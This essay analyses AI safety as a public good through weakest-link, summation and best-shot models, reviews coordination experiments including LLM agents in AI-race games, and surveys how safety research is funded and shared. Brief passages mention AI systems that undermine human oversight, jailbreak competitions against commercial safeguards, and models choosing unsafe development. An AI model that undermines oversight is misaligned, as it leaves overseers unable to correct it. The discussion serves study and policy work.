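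The result for summation also requires F to be a total rather than an average. In *Secure or Insure?*, protection depends on average effort, so each member of a group of N raises the average by only 1/N of its own effort. Contributions then tend to disappear as the group grows. A remedy that depends on how carefully the average developer tests its models might have this problem.

Doubt about the other members does more harm as a weakest-link group grows. In the same paper, users can protect the network jointly or buy private insurance. Suppose an attack would cost each user 10, full protection costs each user 2 and insurance costs 4. Protecting is cheaper if everybody does it. But suppose each user thinks that every other user has a 1% chance of doing nothing, which would make everyone's protection useless. Protecting is then still slightly cheaper on average than insuring in a group of 23,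 but not in a group of 24, so everyone in the larger group insures.

Actors may also know their own costs but not each other's, a case Barbieri and Malueg (2011) analyse in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*. Because the group may include a high-cost member who contributes little, everybody contributes less than they would like, to avoid wasting the excess. The next table uses one version of their example, in which the average unit cost is 0.2 and people would want an amount of 1 if it were free. It compares the average amount supplied in the best equilibrium with the amount members would supply if they knew each other's costs.

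| Number of members | Costs private | Costs known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 |

With five members, none of the good is provided when costs are private, although each member would probably contribute if it could see the others' costs. Barbieri and Malueg also found a simple remedy, in which all members announce their costs and then each contributes the amount that the member with the highest cost would choose. Nobody gains by lying, since a member that exaggerates its cost gets less protection than it wants, and one that understates it may have to contribute more than it wants. But if members can report only that their situation is favourable or unfavourable, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

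This is encouraging for talks between developers, but honesty is easy in the model because all members want more of the same good. A lab that could gain an advantage from its rivals' restraint would be harder to believe.

### Helping the weakest link

If the weakest-link optimum is so far above the equilibrium, somebody should be willing to pay for the extra effort. If C raised its effort from 0.69 to B's limit of 2.30, A and B would match it, and the chance of success would rise from 50% to 90%.

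| Lab | Payoff when each supplies 0.69 | Payoff when each supplies 2.30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.31 | 15.70 | +6.39 |
| B | 4.31 | 6.70 | +2.39 |
| C | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.81 |

C won't do this on its own, because it would lose about 0.81. But A would gain almost eight times that, so it could compensate C and keep most of the benefit. This would bring the group very close to the joint optimum. To reach the optimum exactly, B would have to go beyond its own limit, and it's hardly worth anyone's while to compensate B for that.

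An unconditional gift would make C richer but wouldn't change what C gets from another unit of effort, so C would still supply 0.69. C would supply 2.30 if it were paid just over 0.81 on condition that it did so. A subsidy on each unit could also get C to supply 2.30, but C would have to pay no more than 0.20 a unit, so the subsidy would cost 1.84. The conditional payment is cheaper because it leaves C with almost none of the gain, but C might hold out for more.

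A could also do C's share itself, for instance by sending engineers. If C expects A to make up any shortfall, C will contribute nothing, and A will have to supply 2.30 for itself and another 2.30 for C. Even then, A's payoff is about 13.4, compared with 9.3 if it doesn't help C.

B could also afford to pay C, so the payment is a best-shot good within a weakest-link one. A and B may each wait for the other to pay.

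### When a lab gains by falling short

So far, C has limited its contribution only because effort costs money. In a race, a lab that shows restraint may also lose its chance of getting ahead. Suppose this loss raises C's cost per unit of restraint by 1.5, to 2.5. C values success at 2, so even the first unit isn't worth it, and C contributes nothing. A and B then have no reason to contribute either, and the chance of success falls from 50% to zero.

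C's own limit gives a success rate of 1 − c/2, where c is its unit cost. The rate falls steadily as the cost rises, to 25% at a cost of 1.5 and zero once the cost reaches 2. A fairly modest temptation can therefore do a lot of damage if it affects the lab that cares least about the danger.

C now needs a payment of about 3.96 to supply 2.30, nearly five times the earlier payment, because it would give up 5.76 and get 1.80 back. A and B can still afford this. The alternative is no remedy at all, and compared with that, A would be 15.7 better off and B 6.7, before paying C.

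How much C needs to be paid also depends on how A and B would respond if it cheated. Suppose restraint itself costs C only 1 per unit, and C gains 1.5 for each unit by which it falls short of the others. If C could drop out secretly while A and B went on supplying 2.30, its lead would be worth 3.45, and keeping it in the agreement would again take 3.96. But if A and B would notice at once and stop holding back, C would gain no lead by dropping out, and a payment of 0.50 would be enough. Monitoring would therefore save whoever pays C about 3.45.

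Hirshleifer was optimistic about weakest-link goods because he left out the possibility of gaining at others' expense by contributing less. In the 1983 paper he argued that the weakest-link rule roughly applies in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, and that this explains why people behave so unselfishly in them. An islander who skimps on her dike saves some work but doesn't get her neighbour's land, whereas a developer that exercises less restraint might get its rivals' customers.

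It is less clear how much restraint the group should want from C. If C's lead would only take 1.5 from A and B for every 1.5 C gained, the joint optimum is still a 90.6% chance of success. If the lead would create something of value, such as a useful product that nobody else would make, restraint would give up that value, and the optimum drops to about 86%.

### Who moves first

The labs may not have to decide at the same time. Varian also considers the case where one actor moves first and the second can see what the first has done before it moves.

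Moving in turn helps under weakest-link. The first lab knows that the others will match it up to their own limits, so it supplies 0.69 and they follow. The worse equilibria disappear, including the one in which nobody contributes. Hirshleifer used this argument to justify expecting the best equilibrium, and when Harrison and Hirshleifer had players move in turn in an experiment, the results strongly supported the theory under all three rules. But moving in turn doesn't make C willing to contribute more, so the group gets no further than 50%.

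Under summation, moving in turn can lower the chance of success. If A goes first and commits to supplying nothing, B supplies 2.30. A's payoff rises from 16 to 18, but the chance of success falls from 95% to 90%. If B goes first, it supplies nothing and A supplies 3.00, as before. Varian therefore recommends that the actor with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first, since in this model the actor who cares most may use the first move to avoid contributing. This goes against the usual advice that those who care most should lead by example.

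However, A's refusal has to be believable. Once B has supplied 2.30, A could add 0.69 and gain 1.00 from the higher chance of success. B foresees this, so unless something stops A from contributing later, B will supply nothing. Varian says that best-shot works the same way as summation when actors move in turn. But A's refusal is easier to believe under best-shot, because A would have to spend 3.00 to gain the same 1.00.

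### Fines and standards of care

Governments can use the law to change what each lab gains and loses. Suppose, under summation, that B could supply effort for 0.80 a unit instead of 1. Its benefit-cost ratio would be 12.5, still below A's 20, so A would go on doing all the work even though B could do it more cheaply. Varian proposes fining the actor who can reduce the danger at the lowest cost, and setting the fine equal to what everyone else loses if the system fails. Here B would owe 22 after a failure, because A would lose 20 and C would lose 2. B then has the whole 32 at stake and supplies 3.69, which is the joint optimum and makes success 97.5% likely. (Varian's printed formula adds the fine to the payoff, but the result requires subtracting it.)

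The fine could go to A and C as compensation. That does no harm in this example, since neither should be contributing anyway. But Varian warns that generous damages may lead people to seek injury, and he expects each failure to attract many plaintiffs who all claim as much as they can. A more basic difficulty with AI is that a lab that has just caused a catastrophe may be unable to pay.

Under weakest-link, this kind of compensation backfires. If C has to pay A and B for their full losses after any failure, A and B are equally well off whether or not the remedy works, so they stop contributing. The minimum contribution then falls to zero, whatever C contributes.

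Varian recommends a negligence rule for this case. A court sets a standard of due care, and after a failure only those who fell below it pay the others' losses. The right standard for the three labs is the joint optimum of 2.37. If A and B meet it, C does too, because otherwise it would owe them 30 after a failure. C still meets the standard if temptation raises its unit cost to 2.5. Other equilibria remain possible, but a legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim for. Varian adds that a negligence rule also works under summation, so a regulator who isn't sure which rule a remedy follows might do better with a standard than with a fine.

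But C's payoff under the standard is about −0.55, even without the temptation, so C would be better off with no remedy. A court can impose the standard on a company in its own country. A state in C's position could refuse to join the agreement, and the others would probably have to pay or threaten it.

### Objections to the weakest-link model

Brooks, who used an inner dike to show that an islander could protect herself alone, also thinks that hardly any of the standard examples fit weakest-link theory. Wartime convoys were supposed to sail at the speed of the slowest ship, but a convoy would leave behind a ship with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* was fast enough to cross most of the Atlantic without an escort. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing. Even the chain bridge is a poor example, because early builders twisted vines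 or ropes together so that the rest would hold if one failed.

Brooks also objects to the benchmark. On the island, a shared dike has to be the same height for everyone. If one owner badly wants protection and the other hardly cares, the two may do better in total if the first walls off her own land than if they share a dike of compromise height. The three-lab optimum has a similar weakness, since it requires C to contribute 2.37 units of something C barely wants.

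He accepts that the theory works where everyone has to consume the same amount of the good, but thinks few practical problems meet that condition. Protecting against an AI catastrophe that could reach everybody might be one of them. Most of his counterexamples suggest a milder rule rather than no rule. Arce and Sandler count dike building itself among their examples of weaker-link and better-shot goods. Under a weaker-link rule, A could partly make up for C, so the figures above probably exaggerate how much harm one reluctant lab can do.

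I find his point about private protection harder to dismiss, because it can make a weakest-link problem worse for everyone else. Grossklags and colleagues found that a group can't reach full protection if even one user can insure themselves more cheaply than they can help protect the network.

The same could happen with A, the lab that cares most. Suppose A could buy a shelter that would save 80% of its stake if the remedy failed. It would still have 4 at stake, twice as much as C, and would keep matching C's 0.69. But if the shelter saved 95%, A would have only 1 at stake. It would contribute nothing, and B and C would lose their protection. A state counting on a powerful ally to support a compute limit should therefore ask how well that ally could protect itself if the limit failed.

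## What experiments show about contributions under each rule

The calculations in the previous section often allow several outcomes. Three labs facing a weakest-link good might each contribute 0.69 or nothing, and two possible suppliers of a best-shot good might each wait for the other. Experiments can show which outcome people tend to reach. The players are mostly students or online volunteers with a few euros at stake.

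### The three rules compared

Harrison and Hirshleifer found strong support for the theory among pairs of players who moved in turn. When players instead made sealed bids, each choosing a contribution without seeing the other's, they made only partial progress towards the predicted result.

*Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) compared the rules in larger groups. Students played ten rounds in fixed teams of four, followed by a surprise second set of ten. In each round, each player kept whatever she didn't contribute and also received twice the team's output, which was the average, smallest or largest contribution, depending on the rule. The average works like a sum because team size was fixed. Under this rule, each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member, so a selfish player would give nothing.

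| Rule | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 20 | Average contribution | Output, as a share of the maximum | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 40% | 10% | 31% | 31% | 65% |
| Weakest-link | 42% | 17% | 22% | 13% | 52% |
| Best-shot | 62% | 25% | 35% | 79% | 81% |

People in this experiment undersupplied weakest-link goods the most, though Hirshleifer had expected them to undersupply these goods the least. Weakest-link teams would have earned 50% of the maximum by contributing nothing, and their contributions gained them almost nothing beyond that.

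Best-shot teams did better than the theory might suggest. If all four members had followed the equilibrium in which each decides at random whether to contribute, a team would have had a full contributor only about 60% of the time. The teams still fell short of the ideal, in which one member gives everything and the other three give nothing, for an average contribution of 25%. They gave 35% on average without reaching full output, so they sometimes duplicated effort and sometimes had no full contributor.

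Contributions fell under all three rules as groups played repeatedly. They rose when the game unexpectedly restarted, most clearly under summation, and then fell again.

Croson and colleagues also tried excluding the lowest contributor from the team's output. Average contributions rose to 88% under summation and 99% under best-shot, although most of the best-shot effort was wasted. Under weakest-link they rose only to 44%, a change that was not statistically significant. The remaining members still received only what the lowest contribution had produced. Weakest-link contributions reached 77% when those members also shared the excluded player's portion. Excluding a reckless AI developer from a market might similarly reward its more careful rivals, but it would not remove the danger from what the developer had already built.

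### Group size under weakest-link

The best-known weakest-link experiment is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's reward depended on the smallest choice. Each player earned $1.30 in a round if all chose 7, and $0.70 if all chose 1. But a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

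In groups of 14 to 16, the smallest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who kept the same partner settled on an effort of 7. The equilibria are the same for both group sizes, so the difference must come from what players expected of each other.

A player choosing between effort levels of 7 and 1 gains 60 cents from the higher effort if everyone else chooses 7, and loses 60 cents if anyone else chooses 1. She therefore needs to be at least 50% sure that all the others will choose 7. In a pair, that means being 50% sure of one person, but in a group of 16 she needs to be over 95% sure of each of the other 15, if they choose independently.

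Later experiments have not always found such a sharp effect. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) review them in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* and report that larger groups usually coordinate either worse than small ones or about as well. They also cite evidence that talking beforehand helps larger groups less.

### When nobody knows where disaster begins

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg studied groups of ten who had to contribute enough in total to avoid a disaster. When the players knew the threshold was 150 tokens, 80% of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, the success rate was at most 10%, and average total contributions fell from about 151 tokens to 77. In a second study, published in 2014, the success rate fell to zero even with a range of 140 to 160.

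The payoffs in Carlsson and colleagues' version of the game help explain why. Each player has 20 tokens. The first ten cost 10 cents each to give up, and the rest cost 50 cents each. Every token given up returns 5 cents to each member, and missing the threshold costs each member €15. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have given 135. The last player can avoid losing €15 by giving up 15 tokens, which costs her €3.50. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more token raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point. That is worth about 15 cents to her, plus the 5-cent return, but the token costs her 50 cents. The ten players together would gain about €2 from it.

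Under weakest-link, every member has to reach the threshold, which lies between 10 and 20 tokens per person. If everyone gives 15, a player who drops to 14 saves 50 cents but lowers the chance of success by about nine percentage points, which costs her about €1.36. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium under weakest-link, whereas the wide range of possible thresholds rules it out under summation.

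Carlsson and colleagues found the reverse. The table gives the average chance of success after players had exchanged non-binding pledges.

| Rule | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Summation | 60% | 74% | 50% |

Each figure comes from only eight to ten groups. The fall under weakest-link is statistically significant, but the differences within the summation row are not.

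Average contributions hardly changed under either rule. A small minority of players ruined the weakest-link groups. With the wide range, 5% of players gave nothing. At that rate, a group of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one such player, while a group of three has a 14% chance. In the experiment, 40% of the ten-player groups had a member who gave so much less than the rest that failure was certain.

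Carlsson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why contributions under summation held up here but collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, though they do not settle on either. Players in the newer experiment mostly kept their pledges, unlike those in the earlier ones. Barrett and Dannenberg also gave their players five practice rounds, in which the players saw how others behaved.

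When the threshold was known, pledges raised the success rate from 30% to 90% under weakest-link and from 30% to 60% under summation, even though nothing enforced them. With the wide range of possible thresholds, they raised it less, from 2% to 15% under weakest-link and from 37% to 50% under summation.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold experiments to AI developers, who disagree about how much risk is unacceptable and don't know how others would respond to a warning sign. Mengesha proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies file advance plans for how they would respond to particular emergencies. The paper takes it as established that uncertainty makes cooperation collapse, which is too strong for summation goods. The pledge results give the registry some support, but a 15% success rate is discouraging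 for any weakest-link remedy whose threshold nobody knows.

### People in an AI race

None of these games lets a player get ahead by contributing less. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the temptation to do so directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysing the choices of 338 people who each played a company racing one rival. Every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Safe earned 1 point against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one.

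The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if they had chosen it in every round.

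The next table gives a player's expected points in a race of average length (nine rounds) if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

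At the two higher risks, always playing Unsafe against a Safe rival is a bad strategy, but playing it occasionally is very tempting. If a player chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds and her rival never does, she wins by half a step. Even at the highest risk, this gives her only a 10% chance of a setback and raises her expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

The data supported neither of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han made before running their experiment: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Later, exploratory analysis found that when the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if her rival had just chosen Unsafe. When both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised her odds of choosing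 Unsafe next by about a third.

The evidence that players copy a rival is stronger than the evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that of race position. The race-position effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. It also seems to disappear for a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure. They may well be right, but every player in their experiment faced the same pressure, so they could not measure the effect of reducing it.

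We also can't learn from the experiment which aggregation rule people handle best, because the risk is private. A setback lowers only the payoff of the player who took the risk, so there is no shared safety and there are no contributions to combine. When the maximum risk is 10%, two Unsafe players even have slightly higher expected payoffs than two Safe ones. The race tests something like the temptation that lab C faced in the previous section, without the public good. To test a rule, an experimenter could make a setback hit both players, with a probability that depended on the less careful player's choices (weakest-link) or on the total number of Safe choices (summation).

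### Language models as players

Researchers have also had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play these games. The models are cheap substitutes for human players, and people increasingly delegate decisions to them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but a similar average does not show that it played like people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two.

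Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk. The models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as the most risk-loving type rather than the most cautious. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

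The models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models may do much better. In pilot races with three to five players, neither of the two models tested became steadily more or less safe as the group grew. The payoffs also changed with group size, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding a rival.

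*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that, unlike the race, involves a public good. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster may destroy everyone's savings. Human groups mostly reach the target when that risk is high. Four of the five models gave about an equal share whenever there was any risk, however small. Four of the five also gave when there was no risk, although giving could then only lose them money.

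The pool is a summation good, but it can behave like a weakest-link good in the last round. If all six players give exactly 2 a round, the pool holds 108 before the last round and needs all six to give 2 again to reach the target. If one gives nothing, the others find out too late to make up the difference. Huynh and colleagues often saw this in groups that mixed models. Groups that had given more than they needed to could still reach the target. An AI remedy that depends on total effort might need a similar margin if contributors can drop out late.

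In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 models on a ten-player weakest-link game. It was the easiest of their six games. In it, 64% of play came close to the best outcome for the group, compared with 2.4% in a game about contributing money to a common pool. Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size, but they tested only a narrow range of sizes.

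People find weakest-link games much harder than the models did, probably because each model was playing with copies of itself, which tend to make the same choice. For people, most of the difficulty is not knowing what the others will do. Simulations of this kind therefore probably make weakest-link agreements between rival developers look easier than they are.

### What carries over to laboratories and states

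A handful of AI laboratories or states is closer in size to the pairs and teams of four than to the groups of 14 to 16. That is mildly encouraging for weakest-link remedies, though teams of four still did badly. Developers that have chosen to enter a race are also probably keener on speed than the average student in an experiment.

In the human experiments on aggregation rules, all the players in a game had the same costs and the same stake. When a weakest-link group failed, every member would have been better off if all had contributed, so the group failed mostly because members doubted that the others would contribute. Lab C had a different problem, because more effort wasn't worthwhile for it even if everyone else contributed. Pledges can reduce doubt, but they don't make Lab C want more safety. The jump from 30% to 90% therefore probably overstates what pledges could achieve among actors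 with unequal stakes.

Repeated contact might help AI companies more than it helped the student teams in Croson and colleagues' experiment. The students saw a ranked list of contributions without names, so they could not tell who had contributed little. AI companies know their rivals and can respond to a particular one. But the students could fail in one round and try again in the next, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

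AI developers know less about their rivals' choices than the participants in these experiments did. Players in the race game saw their rival's last move, and teams in Croson and colleagues' experiment saw the full list of contributions. A developer can see the models its rivals release, but usually not which tests they skipped. If people tend to copy a rival's unsafe choices, a developer that wrongly suspects its rivals of cutting corners may do the same.

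The effect of much higher stakes is hard to predict. Human groups in the collective-risk game do better when disaster is more likely, but players in the AI race were no safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The games also leave out people who have no say in the decision, who could suffer most of the harm in an AI catastrophe.

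## Shared safety research: when total effort counts

Anyone can use a published finding, so much AI safety research is prone to the free riding that Croson and colleagues saw among their students. But summation goods have the advantage that when one contributor stops, another can make up the difference.

### When research adds up

In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Their published consensus mentions a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Work like this adds up because each new kind of attack reveals another weakness, whoever finds it. Incident reports, datasets and tests in more languages also accumulate. Replications also help, since a result deserves more trust once a second group has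 obtained it.

The benefit still levels off as more teams join. Suppose each team testing a safeguard has a 10% chance of finding any given weakness, independently of the others. Then N teams find, on average, a share of 1 − 0.9^N of the weaknesses. Ten teams find 65% and twenty find 88%, so the second ten add about a third as much as the first. If all twenty run the same automated attack, they find the same 10%, and nineteen of them add little.

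Some contributions also become less useful over time. Developers learn to do well on a published test without making their models safer, or the models get so good that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Somebody then has to write a new test, so the total that matters is closer to the amount of ongoing work than to the number of papers already published.

Research findings add to the total only if someone adopts them. According to the Singapore consensus, existing methods could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents. It describes the science of preventing AI-made images of child abuse as comparatively mature, with standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. Getting companies to install existing detectors would therefore do more good than another paper on detecting such images.

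### One breakthrough or many small advances

The argument for treating safety research as best-shot is that one method could be decisive. If one team discovered how to make any AI system reliably do what its developer intends, everyone could copy the method and nobody would need the second-best one. Methods can already differ greatly in quality. The Singapore consensus cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was then over ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as models given other treatments after training. The total effort behind all those methods would be a poor measure of how well any model resists.

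Nobody has a decisive safety method yet. Formal verification is a popular candidate, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) call the existing methods inadequate for language models in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Developers instead combine imperfect safeguards. If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three, and a fourth would cut that to 0.16%. Different teams can supply different layers. Layering only works if the safeguards fail for different reasons, because a single trick that defeats all of them makes the extra layers useless.

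Even a search for one decisive method can be a summation problem. If ten teams each have an independent 5% chance of finding it this year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%, and an eleventh team would raise it by three percentage points. The result is best-shot because one success is enough, but a funder deciding whether to pay for the eleventh team should care about the total amount of searching.

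That reasoning fails if a project has to reach a minimum size. If an experiment needs $100 million of computing, ten teams with $10 million each can't run it. This is the best argument for pooling resources in the AI Safety Project that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes. The project could also draw on companies and civil society. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly distinguishes incremental from primary research. Primary research typically requires a large upfront investment and helps many people who didn't pay for it. The paper leaves open how much of each kind AI safety will need.

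| | Closer to summation | Closer to best-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Partial safeguards that work better together | One method makes the others redundant |
| Search | Teams try different approaches | Extra teams would repeat the first team's work |
| Scale | Small projects produce something useful | Only a very large project can succeed |

Most current safety research seems to fit the summation model, in which total effort counts. The exceptions are expensive, and a funder who treats all research as summation could spread money too thinly to pay for any of them.

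### Who has to contribute

Under summation, no single actor is essential if others can do the same work. In the three-lab example, A supplied everything, but if A left, B would take over and the chance of success would fall only from 95% to 90%. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. Great powers might be in this position with AI safety. They could promote safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, though acting alone might also make their rivals race harder.

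Large beneficiaries therefore supply most of the effort, which makes it hard for outsiders to help. Suppose a government pays for one unit of research. A wanted a total of 3.00, so it now supplies only 2.00. The total stays the same, and the government has only saved A some money. If each additional unit of effort costs a lab more than the last, as in the second version of the example, the labs cut back by less. One public unit then displaces about 0.69 units of their own work, and the chance of success rises from about 92% to 94%.

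*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) explains why this could happen with AI alignment, the work of making systems act as their developers intend. A well-aligned chatbot is more useful, so companies already have a commercial reason to do much of this work, and public money might simply replace theirs. Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to favour research that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it improves the product. One of their examples is detecting when a system starts behaving in unfamiliar ways. Companies are more likely to neglect such research because its benefits are hard to measure and go largely to other people. This argument is based on incentives, so we can't use it to estimate how much displacement actually occurs.

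A government can reduce displacement by matching every unit of effort that a lab supplies. Matching halves the cost of effort to A and raises A's limit from 3.00 to 3.69. A and the government each pay for about 1.84 units, and the chance of success rises to 97.5%. If the government had paid for the same 1.84 units unconditionally, A would have cut its own effort to about 1.15 and the total would still have been 3.00.

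### Why some contributions weigh more

The discussion so far assumes that a unit of research counts the same whoever does it. Cornes and Hartley's formula gives each actor's effort a weight, βᵢ, and for safety research these weights may differ a lot. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons why alignment research might depend on the most advanced models. Findings about weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones, and strong systems may be able to do the research themselves. The paper opposes racing and discusses this as an argument that others make for it.

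A higher weight raises an actor's benefit-cost ratio, just as a lower cost does. Suppose access to better models makes each unit of B's research count three times as much. B's ratio rises from 10 to 30, above A's 20, so B becomes the sole supplier even though it values success only half as much as A does. The actor who ought to contribute may therefore be the one with the best access to models, even if another actor has more to lose.

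Such an actor can also fail to contribute what it promised. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, it never kept the promise. University researchers could replace some of the lost ideas but little of the computing power.

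For some questions, outsiders' contributions have a weight close to zero. Developers first use their strongest models internally, to help build and supervise the next ones. Anyone studying this needs to know how much research the models do and how often they undermine human oversight. If a developer keeps those figures secret, no amount of outside research can replace them. If that developer is also the dangerous one, this part of the work behaves more like a weakest-link good.

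Giving outsiders access is therefore a contribution in itself. In principle, an evaluator can test a model without seeing its inner workings and without the developer learning exactly what the tests are. The Singapore consensus says that companies use such arrangements much less than they could. Outsiders can also work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which trail the best closed ones by an estimated three to twelve months. That is close enough for many kinds of research, though possibly not for studying a dangerous ability that has just appeared.

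### Who pays now

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Several funders now each give that much or more. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calls Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, "the biggest funder in the space by far". *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* breaks down the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended to 89 organisations.

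Rival companies also pay into joint funds. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads, has support from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Canada's AI safety institute, among others. According to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, the project's first round drew over 800 applications from 42 countries and funded about one in thirteen. Other companies contribute in kind. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers researchers credits for its Tinker service to study open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

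| Contributor | Reported contribution | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 184 grants listed for 2025, and 46 so far for 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Longview | Over $60 million directed in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic | $100 million planned for 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI | *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* |
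| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned for 2026 | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Schmidt Sciences | A $10 million programme of foundational research | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million to the Alignment Project | Granted AI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant, from August 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab |

Adding these figures up would be a mistake because some are planned spending, some of the money goes to causes other than research, and one funder's grant can reappear in another's total. The table also leaves out what companies spend on safety internally, which could be more than all the spending it lists.

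Government institutes contribute staff and tools as well as money. The British and American institutes have tested models together. An international network of institutes ran a trial of joint testing using Inspect, built by the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. Shared tools like these let later contributors spend their time on new tests.

The pattern of funding for safety research fits the theory only loosely. Philanthropists provide the largest sums for research outside the companies, although the theory suggests that the companies with the most at stake would contribute the most. These donors may value success more than any company does, because they count the benefit to everyone. If so, they have the highest benefit-cost ratio, and under the model others will leave the work to them.

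### What rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets, and that both sides benefited from fewer accidents. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author at all.

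The Singapore consensus calls work that developers can share without losing much competitive advantage "areas of mutual interest". One example is a training-data filter that removes images of child sexual abuse, instructions for making biological weapons and similar content. No developer gains from having such material, and a filter is easy to share. Other examples are agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, common protocols for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and pooled reports of serious incidents, like those that competing aircraft makers already share. Making open-weight models safer also belongs on the list, since a released model crosses borders and its developer can't recall it.

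Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious and consider four dangers of working with a rival: the work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know, while shared computing power could train a harmful system as well as run a safety experiment.

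The two sources seem to disagree about evaluations, which the Singapore consensus includes among the areas of mutual interest. How sensitive an evaluation is depends largely on what it tests. A general program for running tests reveals little sensitive information, and the British institute has published one. But it may take secret knowledge to write and mark a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon. States could share the first kind with a rival and the second only with close allies, or they could agree on a threshold and let each side run its own tests.

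### When safety findings speed up capabilities

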